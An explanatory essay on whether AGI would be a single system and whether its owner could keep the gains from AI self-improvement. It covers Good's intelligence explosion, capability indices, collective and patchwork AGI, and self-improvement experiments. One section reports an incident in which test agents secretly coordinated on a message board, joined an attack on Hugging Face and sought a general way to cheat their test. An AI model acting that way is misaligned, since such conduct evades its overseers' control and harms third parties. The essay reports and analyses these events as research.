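# Whether artificial general intelligence would be one system, and whether its owner could keep the gains from its self-improvement

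## The picture of one self-improving machine and its owner

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above the level of skilled people, though writers disagree about where to set the threshold. Much of the thinking about what would follow its arrival goes back to a short argument by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under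 control, a condition many quotations omit. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Many people now picture one machine in one building that rewrites itself, a little faster each time, until the firm or government that owns it has outrun everyone else and collects the benefits. Good's famous passage instead describes a succession of machines. The philosopher David Chalmers restates it the same way in *The Singularity*, with each generation of machines creating a more intelligent one. Good mentions no rivals and no owner, and the beneficiary is "man" in general, who can stop inventing things. The single building, the race and the owner are additions, and each could be wrong even if Good was right.

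People sometimes describe the machine in this picture as "contained", which can mean two things. The system may be confined to one place and held by one party, or its keepers may have stopped it from acting on the outside world, say by cutting its network connection. Alan Turing had the second sense in mind in a 1951 remark, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), about keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. A system can be contained in one sense but not the other. A model that runs only on one company's servers may still send e-mails and place orders all over the world, while a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded may run in a sealed test environment on each of their computers. Whether an owner can keep the gains is a question about the first sense. The security of test environments matters to that question only where a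 breach would put the system, or a copy of it, into someone else's hands.

This was a thought experiment for most of its history. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision, and OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic has since told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now provides an outside check on the company.

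### Four claims in one picture

The picture bundles together four claims:

1. The capability sits in one bounded system.
2. That system can improve itself.
3. It improves faster than rivals can follow.
4. The gains reach the owner.

"Owner" means the party with legal and practical control of the system. That may be a firm, its managers, its shareholders or a state, and these can want different things.

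In an invented case, a firm called Norrland keeps one model in one guarded data centre. The model improves itself every month, competitors fall further behind, and the profits go to Norrland. All four claims are true in this case, but changing one fact at a time shows that some can be false while others stay true.

Start with the building. Norrland's "machine" turns out to be a dozen different models in rented data centres in five countries, passing work back and forth and relying on other firms' software. The collection still improves itself, the competitors still fall behind and the money still comes in, but nobody could draw a line around one system. Or keep the building and take away the self-improvement, so that every advance comes from two thousand human researchers and a bigger order of chips each spring. Norrland can still pull away by outspending everybody, and still pocket the profit.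 Or let the model improve itself exactly as advertised while two competitors' models do the same at the same pace, four months behind. There is no runaway lead, yet Norrland has its customers on long contracts and earns plenty. Finally, give Norrland the one machine, the self-improvement and the lead, and have its only chip supplier raise prices until the profit is gone. (The model might also pursue something other than what Norrland wants, which would spoil the owner's share in a more basic way.)

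The claims are connected. A system that speeds up its own development has a better chance of staying ahead, and a firm with no close competitor can charge more. These connections make the later claims more likely, but each claim still needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* about the steps from a technical failure to human extinction, warning that support for one step doesn't automatically support the whole pathway. Proof that a model does most of a laboratory's research, for example, would be strong evidence for the claim about self-improvement but would do little to support the claim about who gets the money.

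Self-improvement is also the claim on which people most often misunderstand each other. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology. Others reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. A workable definition between these two is that AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. In that sense, recursive self-improvement has arguably been going on for some time. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next.

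None of that is enough to produce an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" follow. Ideas may become harder to find, so that each improvement takes more effort than the last, or the loop may run short of something that better AI doesn't supply, such as human labour, data or chips. They therefore ask a narrower question, whether AI progress could speed up with no growth in outside inputs, and call that condition self-sustaining acceleration. A system might improve itself for years without meeting that condition.

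The claim about rivals has long been debated, most famously by the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). People who write about intelligence explosions have given less attention to the claim about gains, although Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (dated 1966 in later printings) has a section on the machines' value.

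### From training to a running model

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", as today's leading models do. They are neural networks, which are large webs of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how training sets these weights, which nobody writes by hand. In pre-training, developers show the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may train it further on material from one field, or use reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs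 and penalises bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training a model produces a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable hardware can load and run the model, a step that engineers call inference. A company that wants a thousand copies working on different problems at once needs more chips, but it doesn't have to train the model again. Making another copy takes only as long as copying a file, whereas training a second surgeon takes about as long as training the first. Easy copying is also a risk to the owner, because a thief can copy the file.

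A bare model only turns inputs into outputs. To make it useful, developers wrap it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, a memory and a way to call other models. A scaffold might let the model open a web browser, run a program it has just written, read the error message and try again. Developers use the word "agent" for a model set up in this way to pursue a goal over many steps. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which most people would call "an AI", contains several models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which combines models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software.

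This also changes what "improving itself" can mean. Running a model doesn't normally alter its weights. To get better weights, somebody has to train the model further or train a new one. A model that contributes to AI research is therefore usually writing code or proposing experiments to help produce a different set of weights, its successor. This is closer to Good's succession of machines than to the single machine in the building. Some improvements need no new weights, because a better scaffold can improve performance with the old ones.

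All of this uses compute, meaning computing hardware in use, and compute does three jobs. Training compute makes a model. Experimental compute tests ideas in trial runs whose weights never reach a product. Inference compute runs finished models, for paying customers or for the laboratory's own research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went on final training runs and 90% on experiments. The estimate covers one company in one year and leaves out the chips that served customers. They found no public data on inference compute used in research. The split matters for Good's argument because a machine with excellent ideas about how to build its successor would still need hardware to find out which of them work, and a chip that is testing an idea can't run another copy of the machine at the same time.

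### Putting a number on a lead

Judging whether one system is ahead of another, or extending its lead, requires a measure of capability. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a score. Within one to three years, the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

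The index rests on a simple curve. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a function that gives the score to expect from a model of a given ability. In its standard form, such a logistic curve looks like this:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(C-d)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is the steepness of the curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should get half the marks. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a statistical fit can estimate the tests' difficulties and the models' abilities together. Even if a model from 2023 and one from 2026 have no informative test in common, the chain of overlapping tests between them puts both on one scale. Epoch AI says the index includes 41 benchmarks,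 and a model needs results on at least four to get a score.

Only differences between ECI values are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2025, and there is no maximum. Two smaller relatives of GPT-5 were tested on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A version of GPT-5 nano with an ECI of about 139 solved 8%, and a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of about 142 solved 19%. A three-point difference can therefore more than double a score on a hard test, but it would barely change the score on a test where both models already do well. ECI differences can also be compared with changes in METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. When the index came out, five points corresponded roughly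 to a doubling of that horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 amount to four doublings, or tasks about sixteen times as long.

The index has the same faults as the tests it is built from. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests, which makes it look more capable than it is. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, so the index could understate how far they trail the best private models. Adding new results to the fit also shifts the index's values slightly.

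Epoch treats the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a deeper objection, that benchmark data may only rank models without showing how much better one is than another. A small rise in score could accompany a very large gain in real ability, or almost none.

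If that objection is right, it weakens some uses of the index much more than others. The claim that AI progress has doubled in speed compares distances along the scale, so a one-point gain must represent the same amount of progress at the bottom as at the top. Measuring how many months a follower lagged behind the leader requires only a correct ranking, because the lag ends when the follower's score reaches the leader's old one.

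## What counts as one system

The Epoch Capabilities Index scores individual models, but what a company runs usually includes more than a model. Examples are ChatGPT and the scattered "machine" of the fictional firm Norrland. Whether such a thing counts as one system depends partly on the reason for asking. For questions about ownership, it helps to ask what a rival would need to obtain to have the same capability.

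### From the weights outward

A competitor trying to match Norrland could start with the model weights, which it might steal, buy or download if Norrland published them. The model doesn't have to run in Norrland's building. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the same AI can run on any digital computer that is powerful enough.

A running copy consists of the weights plus a record of whatever it has read, tried and noted since it started. Two copies that were identical on Monday may hold different information by Friday. Norrland could copy this record as exactly as the weights, so it could duplicate an agent halfway through a job with everything the agent had picked up. A competitor with only the weights would have the agent as it was when it started. To match Norrland's agent, the competitor would also need the record, or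 the time to build up its own.

A competitor that wanted to run a thousand copies would need extra chips and some way to divide the work. Running more instances doesn't make the model itself more intelligent, as Genewein and colleagues note, though it could be enough to staff a large organisation. An organisation also has assets that aren't in the weights, such as the records that the copies share and the rules about who may change what.

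The competitor would also need the scaffold software and whatever its tools connect to. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Distributional AGI Safety* that developers usually write a scaffold for one field and build knowledge of that field into it, sometimes at the expense of performance elsewhere. Some of what the tools connect to, such as a search engine, is for sale to anyone and gives Norrland no advantage, but Norrland's customer records do give it one because competitors can't buy them.

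The outermost layer contains the researchers who decide what to train next, the engineers, the power contracts and the data centres. A competitor might match what Norrland can do today without Norrland's researchers, but to match what Norrland will be able to do next year, it would need researchers as good, or AI that can replace them. So the boundary of the system depends on the claim under discussion. It is often enough to include the weights, the scaffold and the chips when discussing current capability, but when discussing self-improvement, the system has to include everything that produces the next model.

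### Where general ability might sit

In the oldest account, AGI is a single general agent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes this as the usual assumption in studies of superintelligence, which treat the AI as a mind that ranks outcomes on a single scale and acts to bring about the best one. The main technical reason to expect such a system is that developers can train all its parts together on one objective, so the parts adjust to each other. To illustrate the benefit, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests in *AGIs as collectives* that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together.

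Drexler thinks general ability doesn't have to belong to a single agent, and he calls his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as something that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translation is one of Drexler's examples. A translation service may have extensive knowledge of the world and still only translate. The set of services becomes general because one of them develops new services when customers need something that no existing service provides. In this account, agents are products that people order for particular purposes.

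In Drexler's account, recursive self-improvement happens as researchers automate the tasks of AI development one after another and use the resulting tools to build better tools faster, with no system rewriting itself. He argues that AI development already works this way, that optimising a system for a task sharpens its focus on that task, and that broad ability is best built up from well-focused skills. He doesn't claim that this arrangement is inherently safe. Widespread, powerful AI services would make it easier to build a dangerous agent, and he leaves to further study how to keep the services as a whole from behaving like an agent.

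Since 2019 the leading products have mostly moved away from Drexler's description, and developers now tend to give one general model many jobs. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial, and may amount to giving the same general model different prompts. This is evidence against Drexler's forecast of how developers would build AI, but it is weaker evidence against his claim that general ability could come from a set of services, because nobody has shown that it couldn't.

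Ngo argues that the owner of a general agent would have strong reasons to copy it, and then to put the copies in contact so that they could share what they found out. He calls the result a collective AGI. He compares it to humans as chimpanzees might see them, a species that took over the world because millions of people passed on what they learned, though no single person was clever enough to do it alone. Each member of the collective is generally intelligent, so members can swap roles, unlike Drexler's services, and they may also have large aims of their own.

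A collective of this kind is more loosely connected than the parts of one network, and Ngo expects it to be less efficient for that reason. But it is easier to reorganise, because its members can change how they work together, much as a company can change its reporting lines far more easily than its employees can rewire their brains. Retraining the whole collective is harder. If one member starts to learn a new skill and gets in the others' way, the group's results fall, and a training method that rewards everyone for those results teaches that member to stop.

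Tomašev and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in which general ability first appears in a group of agents that each lack it. They describe this form of AGI as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

| Account | Is each part general on its own? | What a rival would need |
|---|---|---|
| One general agent | There is only one part | One set of weights and the chips to run it |
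| Task-bounded services | Not necessarily | The services, and the means of developing new ones |
| Collective of copies | Yes | One set of weights, many chips and a way to organise the copies |
| Patchwork | No | Access to a similar network of agents, which may belong to many firms |

### How a patchwork would form

The hypothesis starts from the observation that current AI is uneven. The same model may reason at the level of a doctoral student on a hard problem and then make a basic mistake on an easy one. Agents built on different models, with different tools and scaffolds, have different gaps, so if they can call on each other, one can handle tasks that another does badly.

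Tomašev and colleagues illustrate delegation with a financial report. One agent receives the assignment and delegates the search for market news and company filings to a second. A third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. They say the group can produce an analysis that none of its members could produce alone.

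The example is less convincing than the general idea, because the four agents differ mainly in their tools. A single capable model with a search engine, a document reader and somewhere to run code could plausibly do all four jobs. A group adds more when its members differ in what they can do with the same tools.

Routing would turn occasional help between agents into general ability. A router is software that sends each task to the agent with the most suitable skills or tools, or breaks the task up when no agent can handle it whole. It works only if agents can find and understand each other, which is the purpose of shared standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as progress in the agents themselves. Better routing could also make the change sudden. If the necessary skills already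 exist across the network, a better way of assigning tasks might raise the ability of the whole without improving any agent.

Markets could do the same work without a central router. An agent that lacked a skill would buy it from one that had it, and prices would direct effort towards whatever was in demand. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes markets that people design from those that arise on their own, and markets sealed off from the human economy from those that are permeable to it. An unplanned, fully permeable market would amount to AI agents taking part in the existing human economy. The system would then have no obvious boundary and no single owner.

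How fast this could happen depends on how difficult it is to put agents to work. Firms that adopted electricity and computing had to reorganise first, and measured productivity dipped before it rose. If agents prove similarly awkward to introduce, the network will stay sparse. Some of its members might also be people, doing the physical tasks and a few specialised ones. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided that the agents set the objectives and did the coordinating.

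Developers can test a single model before its release, but a network of agents has no release date, so general intelligence could emerge in one without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks no member could solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects to count as general intelligence, and for clusters of agents that settle into stable, heavy communication. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) adds that safety checks on each agent don't cover what the agents can do in combination.

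One premise has weakened since the hypothesis appeared in December 2025. Tomašev and colleagues suggested that no single agent was close to general, citing evidence that most models had a time horizon of under three hours on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A long horizon in software alone doesn't make a model general. But as single models improve, it becomes more likely that one will reach the threshold before any patchwork does.

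### Pressures to merge and to divide

Coordination takes time and effort, which favours a single system. Every time one agent hands work to another, it has to explain the task, and someone has to check the result. The number of possible pairs also grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Human organisations cope by adding layers of management, but information gets lost as it passes between them.

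AI agents may have less trouble coordinating than groups of people do. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can exchange information very quickly, and that one coordinator could in principle deal with every member directly. If the members are copies of a single model, they are also less likely to work at cross purposes. Easier coordination weakens the argument that AGI would be one system, because it removes a reason to build one large mind, but it also supports that argument by letting a crowd of copies behave more like a single mind.

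Training might push in the same direction. A developer who trains a group on its joint results penalises members that work against each other, so over time the parts may come to act on consistent aims. But any central part can take in only so much information at once, so a large system will probably keep specialised parts that work in parallel, as brains do. Joint training may also produce little coherence if the developer can't tell which member earned the reward, the difficulty Ngo describes.

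Price is the main argument that general intelligence would be divided among several models. Most tasks don't need the most capable model, and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised models to stay slightly cheaper even if the prices of the leading models fall sharply.

The size of the price gap matters, though. Suppose a general model does a job for $10 and a specialist does it for $2. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could fall at least fourfold a year. If both prices fell at that rate for three years, the general model would cost about 16 cents per job and the specialist about 3 cents, so the saving would shrink from $8 to less than 13 cents. If finding the specialist, connecting to it and checking its work cost 20 cents per job, the general model would then be cheaper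 overall. Shared standards are meant to lower the cost of connecting too, so the outcome depends on whether that cost or the price gap falls faster.

Dividing a system into separate services can also limit the damage from mistakes. Developers can test a small service on its own and replace it when it fails, and separate services can check each other's work. Drexler lists competition and adversarial checks among the advantages of his model. The benefit of these checks depends on the checkers having different weaknesses. If three checkers each miss a certain kind of error one time in ten, and their misses are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. Three copies of the same model may all miss it on the same occasions, in which case the second and third copies add almost nothing.

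### Many copies or one larger model

The same problem bears on how much an owner gains by running more copies. *From AGI to ASI* deals with the step from human-level AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it says would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. Under the report's definition, a collective of millions of instances could count as one system, a single ASI.

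It is less certain that the crowd would clear the bar. Genewein and colleagues suggest that human groups do better than individuals mainly because they work in parallel and their members differ from one another. Copies of one model can plainly work in parallel. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question how far the copies can also differ, perhaps by starting from different prompts or information. They say the gains in today's AI groups often come from working in parallel rather than from specialisation.

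Running copies in parallel helps with tasks that can be split. A thousand copies can search a thousand documents in the time one copy takes to search one, but they may be no better than one copy at a problem that needs a single idea none of them can reach. A larger model might reach it. The report also leaves open how further increases in scale would translate into ability, so nobody can say how much larger the model would have to be. The report describes it as hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level instances, each running far faster than today's, would amount to superintelligence. That judgement about an extreme case doesn't settle whether a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips should use them for more copies or for one larger model.

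### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of copies organised itself without anyone's permission. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the group's organisation for METR and Redwood Research, and counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents produced in under a week.

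One agent started the board on July 8, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task as the founder. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the founder handed its work to this better-resourced successor as the founder's computing budget ran down. The successor became a leading coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. The agents also developed conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other, but these didn't always prevent conflicts.

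The number of systems here depends on whether we count sets of weights or running copies. There were two sets of weights, as about 95% of the agents were instances of one internal research model and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 1,200 running copies, each with its own memory and task. The board also gave the copies a shared memory, where an agent's messages remained after a technical reset returned that agent to an earlier state.

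A reader commenting on *AGIs as collectives* proposed a more revealing test: if every connection between two sets of computers is cut and both sides go on pursuing goals, there were two systems. By this test the agents were many systems, because OpenAI had meant to run them without connections to each other, and they were pursuing their tasks before they found each other. The reader also suggested looking for agents that have to treat one another as separate players with different aims. To some extent, these agents did. The successor appointed recruiters, which pressed agents with little budget left to risk failing their own tasks for the sake of the "collective", whereas a single mind wouldn't normally have to persuade its parts to do something.

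Yet the group could do things that its members could not do alone. Wijk and colleagues judge that it reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone. Some experiments required one agent to end its run while others watched what happened, so a lone agent couldn't have carried them out. When the attack began, 533 agents were already on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. But the group never achieved its main aim, a general way to cheat on the test, during the period under investigation, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

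The evidence on organisation depends heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol agents, because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves. They warn that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. An OpenAI researcher also told them that the company had trained the agents in the group to collaborate in certain situations, so the cooperation may be partly due to training and not only to circumstances.

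Ngo's account fits the group best of the four. The members were nearly all alike, each could work alone, and they changed roles as needed. The group was not a patchwork AGI, because it worked on one narrow kind of problem and its abilities came mostly from having many members who shared information. The incident counts against Drexler's argument that collusion among AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. He could fairly reply that his services would be more varied than these agents, most of which shared both a model and a reason to cheat.

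A rival would have gained very little by stealing the organisation. OpenAI held the weights of both models, but nobody there had designed the hierarchy or asked for it, and it formed within days. Another company with the same weights, enough chips and similar tasks could probably have produced a similar one without copying any messages.

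## How AI systems now help to build better ones

The agents on OpenAI's message board changed how they worked together within days, but neither of the two models behind them changed. An AI system improves only when a person or program alters part of it. Which part is altered limits the size of the gain and affects whether it carries over to the next round. Researchers have let models work on the scaffold, the training data, the algorithms and chip-level code used in training, and the weights themselves.

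### Rewriting the scaffold

In 2003, before today's language models existed, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code once it had proved that the change would make it do better. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts that nobody had a feasible way to build one until powerful language-model agents arrived. The proof requirement is also very strict, since hardly any useful change to a large program comes with a proof that it will help.

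The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) tests changes to its code instead of proving that they help. It starts from one coding agent, made of a language model and a simple scaffold, and builds an archive of working agents. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive. The parent edits its own scaffold code, perhaps adding a better tool for viewing files or a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. The edited agent then tries a set of programming tasks. If it still works as a coding agent, the system adds it to the archive with its score, and otherwise discards it. The archive keeps mediocre agents as well as the best ones, because a change that looks useless now may later lead to a good one.

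Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of tasks based on real bug reports from open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model's weights did not change, so the whole gain came from ordinary software that made better use of the model.

The agents became better at coding, but they couldn't edit the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive, so the method of improving them stayed fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions a later system, Hyperagents, in which the way agents are modified can also be edited. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two more successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes into account how well all of an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

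### Writing the training data

A scaffold can only draw out ability that the model already has. Adding to that ability usually means changing the weights through more training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let the model decide what its training consists of. In their method, SEAL, the model writes notes on a short passage, mostly statements that follow from it, and an ordinary training procedure adjusts the weights to fit the notes. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Notes that lead to better answers earn a reward, so over many passages the model gets better at writing notes that are useful for training.

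The model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly when Zweiger and colleagues trained it on the bare passages, and 47.0% when they trained it on its own notes, which it had first practised writing. Training it on notes from GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, gave 46.3%.

However, the model doesn't accumulate what it learns from each passage. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) points out that SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode, so the model keeps only its skill at writing notes. When Zweiger and colleagues applied the updates one after another, the model gradually lost what it had learned from the earlier ones.

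### Speeding up the machinery

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on the programs and hardware around a model. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a second program to score the results. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the scoring program runs each version, and the best versions go into a database that supplies examples for the next round (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

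To train Gemini, Google uses a kernel, a small program that tells a chip how to carry out a frequent calculation. AlphaEvolve made this kernel 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The total fell by much less because this calculation took up only part of the training time, about a twentieth if both figures are right. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it simplified a circuit for one of the company's AI chips.

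These gains last because Google put them into ordinary use. Gemini models also helped to speed up the training of Gemini models, which made Gemini slightly cheaper to build but not more intelligent.

### Editing the weights directly

SEAL lets a model choose what it trains on, but a standard training algorithm still works out the new weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed that algorithm. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights, its marked answers on practice mathematics problems and a limited number of trial runs. Their software blocked the usual training methods. On each turn the model could read its own internal activity, write code that changed its weights, or compare the changed model with the original on the same problems.

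The model's main fault was that it often failed to stop. In one session about 80% of its practice answers ran into the length limit unfinished, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model compared its internal activity on the two kinds of answer and found a direction that separated them. It then weakened that direction slightly in two grids of weights in an early layer:

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

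Here *W* is the grid of weights that produces the layer's output, and *u* is the direction, scaled to a length of one. The product $uu^{\top}W$ gives the part of that output that lies along *u*. The edit removes 5% of that part and leaves the rest unchanged. It raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 problems that were new to the model.

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard, a check on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit an edit. In the first eight sessions under this rule, the model submitted three edits and withdrew from the other five sessions. The best edit raised a single timing setting by 0.5 in every layer of one type, and accuracy reached 63.8%. Fewer answers now ran out of room, so at least some of the improvement came from finishing in time and not from knowing more mathematics. (One of the original answers had repeated the same sentence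 549 times before it hit the limit.)

Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and each accepted edit replaced the one before, so the gains didn't accumulate. The paper emphasizes that accuracy only rose over the sessions, but even if nothing carried over from one to the next, three results would come out in rising order one time in six by chance. Model size also mattered. A 9-billion-weight model from the same family submitted an edit that cut its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

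*Recursive Self-Editing* merges an edit into the model's weights when the edit helps on held-out problems, and the changed model then writes the next edit. Of the methods described here, this one comes closest to the old idea of a machine that rewrites itself.

All of them depend on results that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematics answer is right. A laboratory deciding how to build its next model often has no such check, or has one that requires a large training run.

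### A round of the loop in a laboratory

Suppose a researcher at Norrland, the invented firm from earlier, suspects that its model learns very little from the tenth rewording of the same web page. A model writes the code that finds and removes near-copies from the training data. It then launches a dozen small training runs, some with the copies and some without, and plots the results. Somebody has to judge whether the improvement is real and whether it will hold in a model a hundred times larger, where a wrong guess could waste months of chip time. If the managers accept the change, it goes into the next large training run along with many others. Norrland then tests the finished model and decides whether to sell it or keep it for its own researchers.

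In AI development, AI is used most for coding. According to the METR researcher Kwa (2026), Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. He doesn't conclude that research output rose eightfold, because coding is only part of the job. He also assumes that a line of code is as good as it was before 2025, and no wordier. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

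There is less evidence about judgement. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. When the team repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar. Two cases are very few, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to please. Still, these outcomes are what you'd expect if running an experiment is easier to automate than judging whether it has answered the question.

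Laboratories also publish their own measures. According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures who directs the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude took charge of a quarter of the projects and ran them at the same speed as people had, the index would rise but the pace of progress would not change.

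OpenAI defines its automated research intern more narrowly, as a system that can complete, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

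Some of OpenAI's records suggest slower progress than the benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time. That length grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's time-horizon chart had predicted. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks, which lean towards tasks a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He notes that Anthropic hasn't released comparably detailed data, so outsiders can't run the same comparison for its systems.

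### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff saw Anthropic's internal data while working at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They wanted to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR published its findings on November 5.

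The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's list of what it could examine. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of lines of code, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

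METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that check halfway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

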